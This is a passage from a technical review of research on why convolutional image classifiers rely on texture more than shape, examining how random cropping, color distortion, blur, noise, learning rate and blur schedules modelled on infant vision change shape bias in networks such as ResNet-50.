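If the data determine which cues a network uses, the same network should use different cues on different kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets of everyday photographs (including ImageNet), five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. They augmented the images only with horizontal flips and random crops covering 30% to 100% of the image, a milder range than the usual 8% to 100%.

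They then weakened one cue at a time in the test images. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they applied the smoothing filter, and to remove color, they converted the image to grayscale. Because the datasets had different numbers of classes and different levels of difficulty, they put the results on a common scale:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

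A score of 1 means that the network lost nothing, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than guessing.

On everyday photographs, shuffling the tiles did the most damage, while smoothing and grayscale had small effects. Except on a set of chest images that were already gray, medical networks depended more on color than the others did, which makes sense for tasks such as judging stained tissue or skin lesions. Smoothing hurt satellite networks more than it hurt the other two groups, and removing color also hurt them considerably. Many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repeating patterns with no characteristic outline.

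The comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the ranking of cues within one group, because the alterations were not equally strong. In the researchers' measurements of ImageNet photographs, smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling with a six-by-six grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling could therefore do more damage even to a network that relied on both cues equally. The result for everyday photographs does not contradict the BagNet findings, since shuffling breaks up small contours as well as whole outlines. The researchers attribute the damage mainly to the loss of local shape. The section on test images examines this interpretation and their comparison with people.

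The groups also differed in training history. In the main comparison, the networks for everyday photographs other than ImageNet had first trained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks had started from random values. The researchers therefore also tested the reverse. Networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs were more sensitive to the loss of texture and color than those first trained on ImageNet. Satellite networks first trained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less accuracy under smoothing or grayscale than those trained from scratch, and up to 7% more under shuffling. The broad differences between the groups remained.

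ImageNet training thus made satellite networks less dependent on texture. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ImageNet rewards texture unusually strongly. ImageNet may reward texture more than some other collections of everyday photographs, but this experiment cannot show that. The groups differed in photographs, labels and size all at once, and the researchers measured losses of accuracy rather than shape bias on cue-conflict images.

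### What changing the augmentation can show about the dataset

Hermann and colleagues concluded that the statistics of the training data affect texture bias more than the training objective or architecture does. Their main evidence comes from augmentation. They kept ImageNet's photographs and labels, but changing the crops and adding color distortion, blur and noise was enough to make a ResNet-50 shape-biased.

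The architecture and labels stayed the same, so this is good evidence that neither makes texture bias inevitable. It is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, because blur and noise damage fine texture directly and could reduce texture bias in a network trained on any collection of photographs. The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the photographs from that of the labels, since neither changed.

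To test ImageNet's own effect on texture bias, researchers could train the same network, with the same augmentation, on another large photograph collection such as ecoset, and compare it with the ImageNet-trained version on the cue-conflict images. Neither Hermann and colleagues nor the other studies above made that comparison. Any texture bias that random cropping causes would not be due to the photographs or labels alone.

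## Random cropping

Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping, which alters every photograph before the network receives it, makes shape a less reliable cue than it was in the original image. When a large object fills the middle of a photograph, each random crop shows a different part of its outline, while nearly every crop shows some of its fur or skin. Shape would then predict the label less well than texture, even if the two were equally reliable in the uncropped photographs.

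### How a random crop is made

The standard operation, random resized crop, has four steps:

1. Choose the crop's area at random, from 8% to 100% of the image, with all values equally likely.
2. Choose its aspect ratio (width divided by height) at random, from 3/4 to 4/3.
3. Place the crop at a random position inside the image.
4. Resize it to 224 by 224 pixels.

For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, an area share $s$ and an aspect ratio $r$ give a crop of width $\sqrt{sWHr}$ and height $\sqrt{sWH/r}$. The training program draws new values each time it uses an image, so over 90 passes the network receives 90 different crops of each image.

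The average crop covers 54% of the image. The smallest crops have sides about 28% as long as the image's, and resizing one of these makes the object look about 3.5 times as wide as it would if the whole image were resized. Resizing also squeezes or stretches any crop that is not square. The scale of a texture therefore varies from crop to crop, but enlarged fur is still recognizable as fur.

A center crop is much milder. The usual version resizes the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels. This keeps the same 77% of a square photograph on every pass.

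### How often a crop contains the whole object

A simplified case shows how much of an object's outline random cropping removes. Suppose the image is a square of side 1, all crops are square, and the object is a square of side $b$ in the center of the image. A crop with area $s$ has side $c = \sqrt{s}$.

Take the horizontal direction first. The crop's left edge can lie anywhere from 0 to $1-c$. The object runs from $(1-b)/2$ to $(1+b)/2$, and the crop has to start before the object does and end after it. The share of positions that satisfy both conditions is

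$$p(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c < b \\[4pt] \dfrac{c-b}{1-c} & \text{if } b \le c < \dfrac{1+b}{2} \\[8pt] 1 & \text{if } c \ge \dfrac{1+b}{2} \end{cases}$$

The vertical direction works the same way and is independent, so a crop of side $c$ contains the whole object with probability $p(c)^2$. Averaging over all areas from the minimum $m$ to 1 gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1-m}\int_m^1 p(\sqrt{s})^2\,ds$$

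With the standard minimum crop area of 8%, about 56% of crops contain the whole of an object half as wide as the image. Crops that cover at least 56.25% of the image always contain the object, and they make up 47.6% of all crops. Crops that cover between 25% and 56.25% make up another 34% and contain it about a quarter of the time, which adds 8.7 percentage points. Smaller crops never contain it.

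A crop must cover at least 64% of the image to contain an object 80% as wide as the image, and 61% of standard crops are smaller than that. Only about 25% of standard crops contain the whole object. The table gives the results for the standard minimum crop area and the four larger minimums that Hermann and colleagues tried.

| Minimum crop area | Average crop area | Crops with the whole object, if it is 50% as wide as the image | Crops with the whole object, if it is 80% as wide |
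|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (standard) | 54% | 56% | 25% |
| 16% | 58% | 62% | 27% |
| 32% | 66% | 76% | 34% |
| 48% | 74% | 95% | 44% |
| 64% | 82% | 100% | 64% |

These object sizes are realistic. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), tight boxes around the objects in ImageNet photographs cover 33% of the image on average. A centered square of that area is 57% as wide as the image, and about 49% of standard crops would contain all of it.

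The calculation is strict because it counts a crop that trims a sliver from the object the same as one that shows only its flank. It is also generous because it assumes a centered object, and real objects are often off-center. Even the smallest crop in the example includes some of the object, but *DeiT III* (2022), a paper on training image classifiers, notes that crops of real photographs often miss the labeled object altogether. Such a crop contains neither the object's shape nor its texture, so it teaches the network to predict the label from the background.

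With cropping, a network can also learn to identify an object from one part. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, trained ResNet-50 with different minimum crop areas and examined which classes it confused. ImageNet has classes for both cars and wheels. A small crop from a photograph of a car can look like a typical photograph of a wheel but keeps the label "car", so the network learns to classify photographs of wheels as cars. This supports the part of the hypothesis about outlines, since the network learns to identify a car from only part of it. It does not show a shift towards texture, because a wheel is a local shape.

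### Random crops against center crops

Hermann and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly by training four networks on ImageNet, once with random crops and once with center crops, and then testing all of them on the cue-conflict images. Each cell of the table lists the random-crop figure first and the center-crop figure second.

| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
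| Shape bias | 28.2% → 37.5% | 11.2% → 15.8% | 19.5% → 28.4% | 23.1% → 27.9% |
| Shape match | 16.4% → 19.3% | 7.6% → 10.7% | 11.7% → 16.3% | 15.1% → 19.8% |
| Texture match | 41.8% → 32.1% | 60.1% → 57.1% | 48.4% → 41.1% | 50.2% → 51.2% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 56.4% → 50.7% | 71.8% → 62.5% | 76.6% → 70.7% | 80.3% → 77.3% |

Shape bias was 5 to 9 points higher with center crops in all four networks. Shape match also rose in all four, so the networks classified more images by shape, not just fewer by texture. In Inception-ResNet v2, texture match rose slightly, so the whole increase in shape bias came from shape match. In AlexNet, the drop in texture match alone would have raised shape bias from 28.2% to 33.8%, more than half of the total change.

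The effect is modest, though. All four networks remained texture-biased with center crops, and even AlexNet was more than 12 points short of 50%.

The size of the effect on ResNet-50 is also less certain than it appears in the table. Hermann and colleagues trained two more ResNet-50s with center crops for other experiments, and these had shape biases of 25.9% and 25.2% instead of 28.4%. The first used the PyTorch implementation. The publicly available PyTorch version, trained with random crops, scored 22.1% in their test, a difference of less than 4 points. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the two PyTorch networks also differed in batch size (the number of images per training step). Center crops gave a higher shape bias in every case, but the effect on ResNet-50 could be from about 4 to 9 points.

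### Larger random crops

If random crops favor texture because they cut up outlines, larger crops should favor it less. Hermann and colleagues raised the minimum crop area for ResNet-50 from 8% to 16%, 32%, 48% and 64%, without changing the aspect ratios or anything else. Shape bias rose as the minimum area increased, and accuracy on ImageNet fell.

This result is what the hypothesis predicts, and it shows that the difference between random and center crops is not due to some peculiarity of center crops. But a larger minimum area also makes crops of the same photograph more alike and the objects in them smaller, so the series cannot show which of these changes matters.

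### Whether lower accuracy explains the difference

Center crops made every network less accurate but raised shape match. The rise is evidence that lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the networks' weaker texture recognition, since a generally weaker network should recognize fewer shapes too.

Hermann and colleagues also tracked both versions of Inception-ResNet v2 throughout training. Texture match peaked very early in both and then declined, so an undertrained network would look more texture-biased. This counts against undertraining as the explanation for the weaker texture bias with center crops. The version with center crops had the higher shape match at every stage, so the gap did not depend on when the experimenters scored each version. They had scored each at its most accurate point, which came after 122 passes through the data with random crops but only 58 with center crops.

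Shape bias can also change with little change in accuracy. In a separate experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the 16 everyday classes with many combinations of learning rate (how far each training step changes the filters) and weight decay (which pulls the filters towards zero). Higher learning rates gave more shape matches and a higher shape bias. Accuracy depended mainly on the product of the two settings and relatively little on the learning rate itself.

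### Whether less varied images explain it

With center crops, the network receives the same view of each photograph on every pass, apart from mirroring. Perhaps this lack of variety raises shape bias, and whether the crops cut through outlines makes no difference.

A supplementary table in the same paper has some of the best evidence on this. Hermann and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained with center crops and no mirroring, which had a shape bias of 25.2%, and added other kinds of variation one at a time. Rotating images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees lowered shape bias to 19.1%. Cutout, which blanks out a random part of the image, lowered it to 20.3%. Both results are close to the 19.5% of the ResNet-50 trained with random crops. In both cases, shape match fell while accuracy rose slightly.

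So adding variety can reduce shape bias, but it depends on the kind of variety. Random noise also makes the images more varied, yet it raised shape bias considerably (see the next section). Cutout, like cropping, hides part of the object. Rotation hides nothing, but it makes the orientation of the outline unpredictable, whereas fur looks much the same upside down. All these results would fit a broader hypothesis that augmentation favors texture when it makes an object's outline less consistent than its surface. That is an interpretation after the fact, but the rotation result does count against the narrower claim that only cutting up outlines matters. When training already included random crops, rotation and cutout made little difference, with shape biases of 19.4% and 21.4%.

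A cleaner test would vary the images while keeping outlines mostly intact. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, trained networks in ways that come close to this. To find out why random resized crop improves accuracy, they separated the change in position from the change in size. ResNet-18 classified 63.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly with center crops, 67.9% with fixed-size crops at random positions, and 70.1% with standard random crops. The fixed-size crops cover 77% of a square image, as a center crop does. They would never cut into a centered object half as wide as the image, and they would trim at most about 3% of the width of a centered object 80% as wide as the image.

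They also kept the standard range of crop areas but made large crops more common. When the average crop covered about 92% of the image, accuracy was 69.3%, less than a point below the standard recipe. A network can evidently get most of the benefit of varied crops while the outline usually stays intact. If such a network had the same shape bias as one trained with center crops, the difference in shape bias between center and standard crops would likely come from cutting up outlines, whereas if it matched one trained with standard crops, the likely cause would be variety. Bouchacourt and colleagues measured accuracy and how stable the networks' features were under changes to the image, but not shape bias.

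*DeiT III* gives another reason to think that larger crops lower accuracy because they reduce variety. It compared random resized crop with a simpler random crop that covers much more of the image and keeps its proportions. Random resized crop gave better accuracy on ImageNet-1K, but the simpler crop did better on ImageNet-21k, which has many more photographs. Training seems to need less variation from cropping when there are enough different images. Repeating the shape-bias comparison on ImageNet-21k would therefore allow large crops without a loss of accuracy.

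### Whether object size explains it

Random cropping also changes how large objects look. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, pointed out that a random crop enlarges whatever it contains, whereas ordinary testing uses a center crop. The same object is therefore smaller in testing than in training. For a square image and a square crop of side $c$, the ratio of its widths is

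$$\frac{\text{width in testing}}{\text{width in training}} = c \times \frac{256}{224}$$

The estimated ratio averages about 0.80 and is about a third for the smallest crops. The mismatch measurably reduces accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels was 77.0% accurate when tested at 224 pixels and 78.4% at 288, where objects are larger.

The mismatch is greater in the cue-conflict test, because Hermann and colleagues gave the networks whole images without enlarging them to 256 pixels. For a network trained with random crops, the average ratio is then the average of $c$, about 0.71. For one trained with the usual center crops, it is 224/256, about 0.88. The networks trained with random crops therefore had the larger mismatch, which might have made them worse at recognizing shapes.

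Another result from Hermann and colleagues makes this unlikely, at least for AlexNet. They trained an AlexNet with standard random crops, froze its convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining layers with the milder fixed-size crops, so that those layers learned from objects at about the size that center crops give. Touvron and colleagues correct the mismatch in a similar way, by retraining only the last layers at the test size. If unfamiliar object sizes had been causing errors in AlexNet's final layers, retraining should have raised its shape bias, but the bias stayed almost the same, at 30.6% before and 29.9% after. The result also suggests that cropping affects the features in the convolutional layers, not just how the final layers use them. It doesn't show whether the convolutional layers had adapted to larger objects.

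Experiments that change the size of the test object suggest the same thing. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) used cue-conflict images with the texture outside the object removed. Shrinking the object to half its size raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 66.3% to 87.7%. Multiplying the shape and texture percentages by the share of images that the network classified by either cue gives a shape match of about 44% before and 50% after, and a texture match of about 22% before and 7% after. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* also found a lower shape bias for larger objects in most of the models it tested. If networks rely more on shape when objects look small, the mismatch should have raised the shape bias of the networks trained with random crops, and the true effect of cropping could be larger than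 the measured one. However, the comparison is imperfect because shrinking an object also removes fine texture detail and adds empty background around it.

### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the controlled comparison of random and center crops with a more recent training recipe. Kirichenko and colleagues cite the finding, but their experiments with crop area measured accuracy, not shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) gives shape biases of 22.3% for the original ResNet-50 and 23.1% for a version from timm, a widely used library of image models. Without a version trained on center crops for comparison, these scores cannot show how much of the texture bias comes from cropping.

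## Color distortion, blur and noise

Random cropping makes an object's outline less consistent from one training pass to the next. If training instead varies an object's surface and preserves its outline, texture becomes a worse guide to the label, and a network should rely on it less. Geirhos and colleagues had already reduced reliance on texture this way by rendering photographs in the style of paintings, but people don't learn to see from such images, so Hermann and colleagues looked for alterations closer to ordinary experience. They noted that most photographs in large collections show well-lit scenes, whereas people see the same things in all kinds of light. They suspected that human-like use of shape might require more varied images than ImageNet contains.

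"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" tested six operations from SimCLR: color distortion, blur, noise, Sobel filtering, rotation and cutout. Each experiment trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with the usual labels and random crops, and applied one of these operations to a random half of the images in each batch.

### What each operation does to an image

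Color distortion usually shifts an image's colors and sometimes removes them altogether. Orange fur may turn green or gray, but the stripes and outline remain. Color matters a good deal to ordinary networks. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found that converting ImageNet photographs to grayscale lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from 73.9% to 62.4%.

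Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. The width of the neighborhood depends on a number $\sigma$, measured in pixels. If a pattern of smooth stripes repeats every $\lambda$ pixels, blur leaves this share of its contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 2$ pixels leaves stripes 4 pixels apart with less than 1% of their contrast, while stripes 40 pixels apart keep 95%. Individual hairs disappear, but a leg or an ear remains visible with softer edges. This is why *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) uses Gaussian blur to remove texture from test images. However, larger textures, such as a giraffe's patches, remain visible after blurring.

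Gaussian noise adds an independent random value to every pixel, which makes it equally strong at all frequencies $f$ (how often a pattern repeats across the image). It affects fine detail most because photographs have little power at high frequencies. According to Kihara and colleagues, power in ImageNet photographs falls roughly as $1/f^{2.46}$, so patterns ten times finer have nearly 300 times less power. Noise can therefore obscure an animal's fur while barely affecting its outline.

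Sobel filtering replaces an image with a map of where brightness changes sharply. The map keeps an object's outline, but also the many small edges inside a textured surface. Rotation and cutout leave the visible surface unchanged.

Half of the training images are unaltered in these experiments, so texture is still useful some of the time. A network could learn to use texture in unaltered images and shape in altered ones. The cue-conflict images have no added noise or blur, so shape bias will rise only if what the network learns from altered images carries over to unaltered ones.

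### One operation at a time

The table gives the results for each operation. The last column comes from a second set of networks, which Hermann and colleagues trained with center crops and no mirroring and describe in the same paper's supplementary material.

| Added operation | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias with center crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
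| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 25.2% |
| Rotation | 19.4% | 10.8% | 45.1% | 75.7% | 19.1% |
| Cutout | 21.4% | 12.3% | 45.2% | 76.9% | 20.3% |
| Sobel filtering | 24.8% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 71.2% | 25.1% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% | 29.6% |
| Color distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

Noise had the largest effect. With it, the network classified about 66 more of the 1,200 cue-conflict images by shape and 115 fewer by texture. Color distortion and blur also raised shape match, so these networks did more than lose their ability to recognize textures. Sobel filtering raised shape match by only about one point, and the drop in texture match alone accounts for about two thirds of the change in shape bias.

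Rotation and cutout clearly lowered shape bias only in networks trained on center crops (see the section on cropping). Neither makes texture less reliable, and random crops had already made the outline less consistent.

Hermann and colleagues report that the helpful operations had stronger effects with center crops than with random ones. If the effect is measured as the gain over the matching baseline, this is true of noise, which added 17 points instead of 11, and of color distortion, which added 8 instead of 6. It isn't true of blur, which added slightly less with center crops, or of Sobel filtering, which added nothing and reduced ImageNet accuracy from 69.7% to 52.4%.

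The drop in texture match after color distortion is also hard to interpret. The textures in cue-conflict images keep their original colors, so a network that stopped relying on color would score lower on texture even if it used patterns like fur and stripes as much as before. The rise in shape match is better evidence that the network uses shape differently.

### Adding the operations together

In another series of experiments, Hermann and colleagues added changes one at a time, keeping all the earlier ones. "Stronger augmentation" means altering images with a probability of 75% instead of 50%, and "longer training" means 270 passes instead of 90.

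| Cumulative change | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + Color distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + Minimum crop of 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
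| + Stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + Longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Color distortion, blur and noise together raised shape bias to 36.1%, so the network was still clearly texture-biased. Raising the minimum crop area from 8% to 64% produced the largest single gain, 12.6 points. Shape bias passed 50% only when the experimenters also altered more of the images. If the program applies each of the three operations independently, about one image in eight receives none of them at a probability of 50%, but only one in 64 at 75%.

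Each step increased shape bias, but the gains do not sum exactly, although Hermann and colleagues call the effects additive. Noise raised shape bias by 11.2 points on its own and by 5.4 points after color distortion and blur. The operations may partly overlap, since blur removes some of the fine texture that noise would otherwise hide.

The paper reports the same shape bias, shape match and texture match for noise alone as for color distortion plus blur (30.7%, 17.2% and 38.8%), although the two networks differ in ImageNet accuracy. This may be a coincidence or a copying error in one of the tables. Noise again had the largest effect in the center-crop experiments, so its ranking is more secure than its exact figures.

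The final network meets the definition of shape-biased but remains far from human performance. It assigned 38.3% of the cue-conflict images to their shape class and 23.3% to their texture class. The remaining 38.4% matched neither cue, almost the same share as under the standard recipe.

Accuracy on sketches, which contain little of an object's natural texture, rose from 22.4% to 30.9% over the first four changes, so the altered training images helped with more than the cue-conflict test. The last two changes added another 13.5 points of shape bias but did not improve accuracy on sketches. They may have made the network better at ignoring a conflicting texture but not at recognizing a shape on its own.

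### How much noise can do

Later experiments with noise gave very different results. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, trained a ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise used to train diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. This noise fades the picture as it adds random values:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$$

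Here $x$ is the original image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The resulting image is almost clean when $a$ is near 1 and almost pure noise when $a$ is near 0. After 300 passes, the network had a shape bias of 57%, compared with 21% for a standard ResNet-50.

When Jaini and colleagues added noise to the test images as well as the training images, the network's shape bias rose from 57% to 78%. They compare the 78% with the 62% that Hermann and colleagues reached by combining several changes, and conclude that noise alone does substantially better. But noise in a test image hides some of its texture, so the 78% partly reflects a change in the test. Comparing 57% with 62% is fairer, since both networks classified the cue-conflict images without added noise. Adding noise during testing also lowered average accuracy on 17 sets of drawings and distorted images from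 57% to 43%.

Kihara and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Training a ResNet-34 with Gaussian noise raised its shape bias from 21.2% to 25.8%. The strength of the noise may explain much of the difference between the studies. ImageNet accuracy rose from 73.9% to 74.4% in the experiment by Kihara and colleagues but fell by a point in the one by Hermann and colleagues, which suggests that Kihara and colleagues used milder noise. The networks, training schedules and scoring methods also differed. Noise reduced texture bias in all three studies, but by different amounts.

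Jaini and colleagues think that noise works by making networks rely on coarse patterns, which survive it, instead of fine ones. Among the models they compared, those that did better on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.59). Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found a similar correlation of 0.66 among 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, but there were clear exceptions. When fine detail was removed from photographs, the standard ResNet-50, with a shape bias of 21%, kept 63% of its accuracy on average, while a version trained on stylized images, with a shape bias of 81%, kept only 56%. A network can therefore classify blurred photographs fairly well and still rely on texture when shape and texture conflict.

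Better performance on blurred images does not by itself show that a training method has increased shape bias. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the early layers of a ResNet-18 to respond similarly to an image and a blurred copy of it. Accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images rose from 70.9% to 72.8%, but accuracy on noisy ones fell from 51.5% to 49.6%. They did not measure shape bias, but their results show that learning to cope with blur need not help with noise, even though both obscure fine detail.

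### The trade-off with accuracy

Over the cumulative series, shape bias rose by 42.7 points and ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5. Color distortion and blur together added 11.2 points of shape bias and slightly raised accuracy. Accuracy then fell by 0.9 points with noise, 2.4 with larger crops, 1.5 with stronger augmentation and 0.9 with longer training.

If texture helps to predict ImageNet's labels, a network that uses it less should lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs. But the loss may not come entirely from using less texture. Larger crops also lower accuracy by making the training images less varied, as the previous section described. This lack of variety might also explain why longer training reduced accuracy here, since a network that sees similar views of each photograph 270 times may start to memorize them.

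Gavrikov and Keuper found the same trade-off in their 48 networks. As shape bias rose, accuracy on ImageNet and closely related test sets fell steadily, with no major exceptions. Modern training recipes designed for high accuracy produced shape biases of 13% to 17%, lower than the 21% of the original recipe. Gavrikov and Keuper note that this correlation does not show that shape bias lowers accuracy, but question whether a strongly shape-biased ResNet-50 could do well on ImageNet without additional data.

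Within a more moderate range, shape bias and accuracy can rise together. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on class labels with SimCLR's random crops, color distortion and blur. It had a shape bias of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 21.9% and 75.8% for an ordinary version. This result suggests that networks can become considerably less texture-biased without losing accuracy, although no network in these experiments passed 50% shape bias without some loss of accuracy. The section on training objectives compares this network with SimCLR itself.

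*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) tested 39 operations one at a time on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Several improved accuracy on both ordinary and altered images. Rotation, for example, raised accuracy on ordinary images from 89.1% to 93.8%. The baseline used no augmentation, so almost any added variety could help, much as rotation slightly improved accuracy in the center-crop experiments above. The gains are also uncertain. All the reported accuracies for ordinary images are multiples of 1/256, and the batches contained 256 images, so the figures may come from a single batch. If so, each has a margin of error of several percentage points.

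The same study found that networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on sketches, silhouettes and stylized images but worse on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions. Whether a higher shape bias is useful therefore depends on the images a network has to classify, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is only one measure of its drawbacks.

### How natural the alterations are

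Hermann and colleagues call color distortion, blur and noise "naturalistic", meaning that they resemble variation in what people see more closely than style transfer does and require no paintings. They also describe the changes as qualitatively similar to those produced by the human visual system and its surroundings. They did not measure how often people encounter such changes or how strong the changes are.

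The comparison is most convincing for color and brightness. A white wall reflects different light at noon and at sunset, and colors fade in near darkness. Golpayegani and colleagues found indirect evidence that ImageNet lacks some of this variation. Of their 39 operations, darkening the training images improved accuracy on altered images the most, which they took as a sign that most ImageNet photographs have similar lighting. This supports the premise about well-lit photographs, although they measured accuracy, not shape bias. SimCLR's color distortion also changes colors more than ordinary lighting does, since ordinary lighting rarely makes a brown dog look green.

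Blur also occurs in human vision, when an object is outside the center of gaze or out of focus. But a person can usually turn towards the object and see it clearly a moment later. The training program alters each image at random and never presents the sharp and blurred versions to the network as two views of one scene. A later section covers training schedules that change blur and contrast over time to imitate a child's development.

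Noise is the least natural of the three. Independent random values in every pixel look like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Human vision is also noisy in dim light, but people don't see visible grain in daylight. Hermann and colleagues took their noise setting from SimCLR but didn't state its strength in their paper, which makes a closer comparison with human vision difficult. The strongest diffusion-style noise hides the object almost completely and has no counterpart in ordinary sight.

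The results show that training on altered photographs can make networks rely more on shape. They are weaker evidence that people rely on shape because they have seen similar alterations, since the operation with the largest effect when tested alone is also the one least like everyday experience.

### Learning rate and weight decay

Noise can also enter training without any change to the images. Hermann and colleagues studied this in the learning rate and weight decay experiment mentioned in the section on cropping. They trained ResNet-50 on 16,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of the 16 everyday classes, for 40,000 steps of 256 images. This is 640 passes through the dataset, compared with 90 passes through all of ImageNet in the main experiments. They averaged three runs for each combination of settings and excluded combinations with less than 70% accuracy.

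Higher learning rates and higher weight decay were both associated with a higher shape bias. Shape match peaked at the highest learning rate that allowed reliable training, and texture match peaked at the lowest learning rate tested. Shape bias ranged from about 15% to 30% across these settings, so they affected it about as much as some of the image alterations did, but none of them made the network shape-biased. The most accurate settings did not produce the highest shape bias.

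Hermann and colleagues suggest that the randomness of large training steps may act like noise in the images. Each step estimates the best direction of change from one batch instead of the full dataset, so the direction is partly random. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ the correct direction and $\varepsilon$ the random error of the batch, a step changes the filters $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(g + \varepsilon)$$

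The error has a variance of about $v/B$, where $B$ is the number of images in the batch and $v$ depends on how much single images disagree. Doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps needed to move a given distance along $g$, but it quadruples the variance that each step adds. The total variance over that distance therefore doubles:

$$\text{variance} \propto \frac{\eta\,v}{B}$$

Weight decay can have a similar effect in ResNet-50. It shrinks the convolutional filters, which barely changes the network's predictions because the network rescales each convolutional layer's output to a standard range. However, shrinking the filters makes each training step larger relative to them.

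This explains how both settings could add randomness, but not why randomness should favor shape. Noise in an image hides fine detail more than coarse detail. Errors in a training step, however, affect the filters directly and have no obvious connection to fine detail. The hypothesis predicts that, at a fixed learning rate, smaller batches should increase shape bias because they make each step more random. Hermann and colleagues did not vary batch size in this experiment, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

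## Training images that imitate the development of human vision

The alterations in the previous section stay equally strong throughout training. Human vision, however, starts out poor and improves. Newborns have blurry sight, weak color vision and low contrast sensitivity, so they miss faint differences between light and dark. Standard training gives a network sharp, colorful, high-contrast photographs from the start. Several researchers have suggested that this difference helps explain why people rely on shape. An infant who cannot see a cat's fur can still see its rough shape, and later learning may build on what the infant learned first.

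Some evidence for this comes from children who began to see only after cataract surgery, so their first visual experience was sharper than a newborn's. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies finding that such children can tell faces apart by single features but miss changes in how the features are arranged. This fits the hypothesis, but it concerns faces, not texture and outline. The time these children spent without normal sight could also have had its own effects.

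### Blur early in training and blur throughout

Earlier computer experiments imitated only the improvement in acuity. In 2018, Vogelsang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on photographs of faces that were blurred at first and became sharper during training. The network learned to recognize faces over a wide range of blur, while a network trained only on sharp photographs could recognize only sharp ones. The same method worked poorly for objects. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024), Jang and Tong explain that their networks soon lost the ability to recognize blurry objects once clearer images let them use fine detail.

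Avberšek and colleagues report a similar result in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*. Their networks, trained on images that went from coarse to fine, relied more on coarse patterns when coarse and fine patterns conflicted, but the effect lasted only if some blurred images stayed in the training set.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, used the cue-conflict images to compare the effects of blur early in training and blur throughout. They trained AlexNet for 60 passes on about 40,500 ImageNet photographs sorted into the 16 everyday classes. One version was trained only on sharp images, one only on blurred images ($\sigma = 4$ pixels), and one on a half-and-half mixture throughout. For a fourth version, the blur started at 4 pixels and fell by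 one pixel every ten passes, so the last 20 passes used sharp images. They trained eight copies of each version.

Constant blur raised shape bias the most, followed by the mixture and then the change from blurred to sharp, but the network with constant blur had much lower accuracy on stylized images. None of the networks came close to human shape bias. The network that began with blur ended up little better at recognizing blurred objects than the one trained on sharp images, even though the learning rate in the final 20 passes was only a hundredth of its starting value. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, blur had little effect on shape bias, but this result is hard to interpret because those networks classified so few cue-conflict images correctly by either shape or texture.

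Jang and Tong obtained a larger effect with stronger blur. They trained eight convolutional networks on ImageNet under three conditions:

- Standard training used only clear images.
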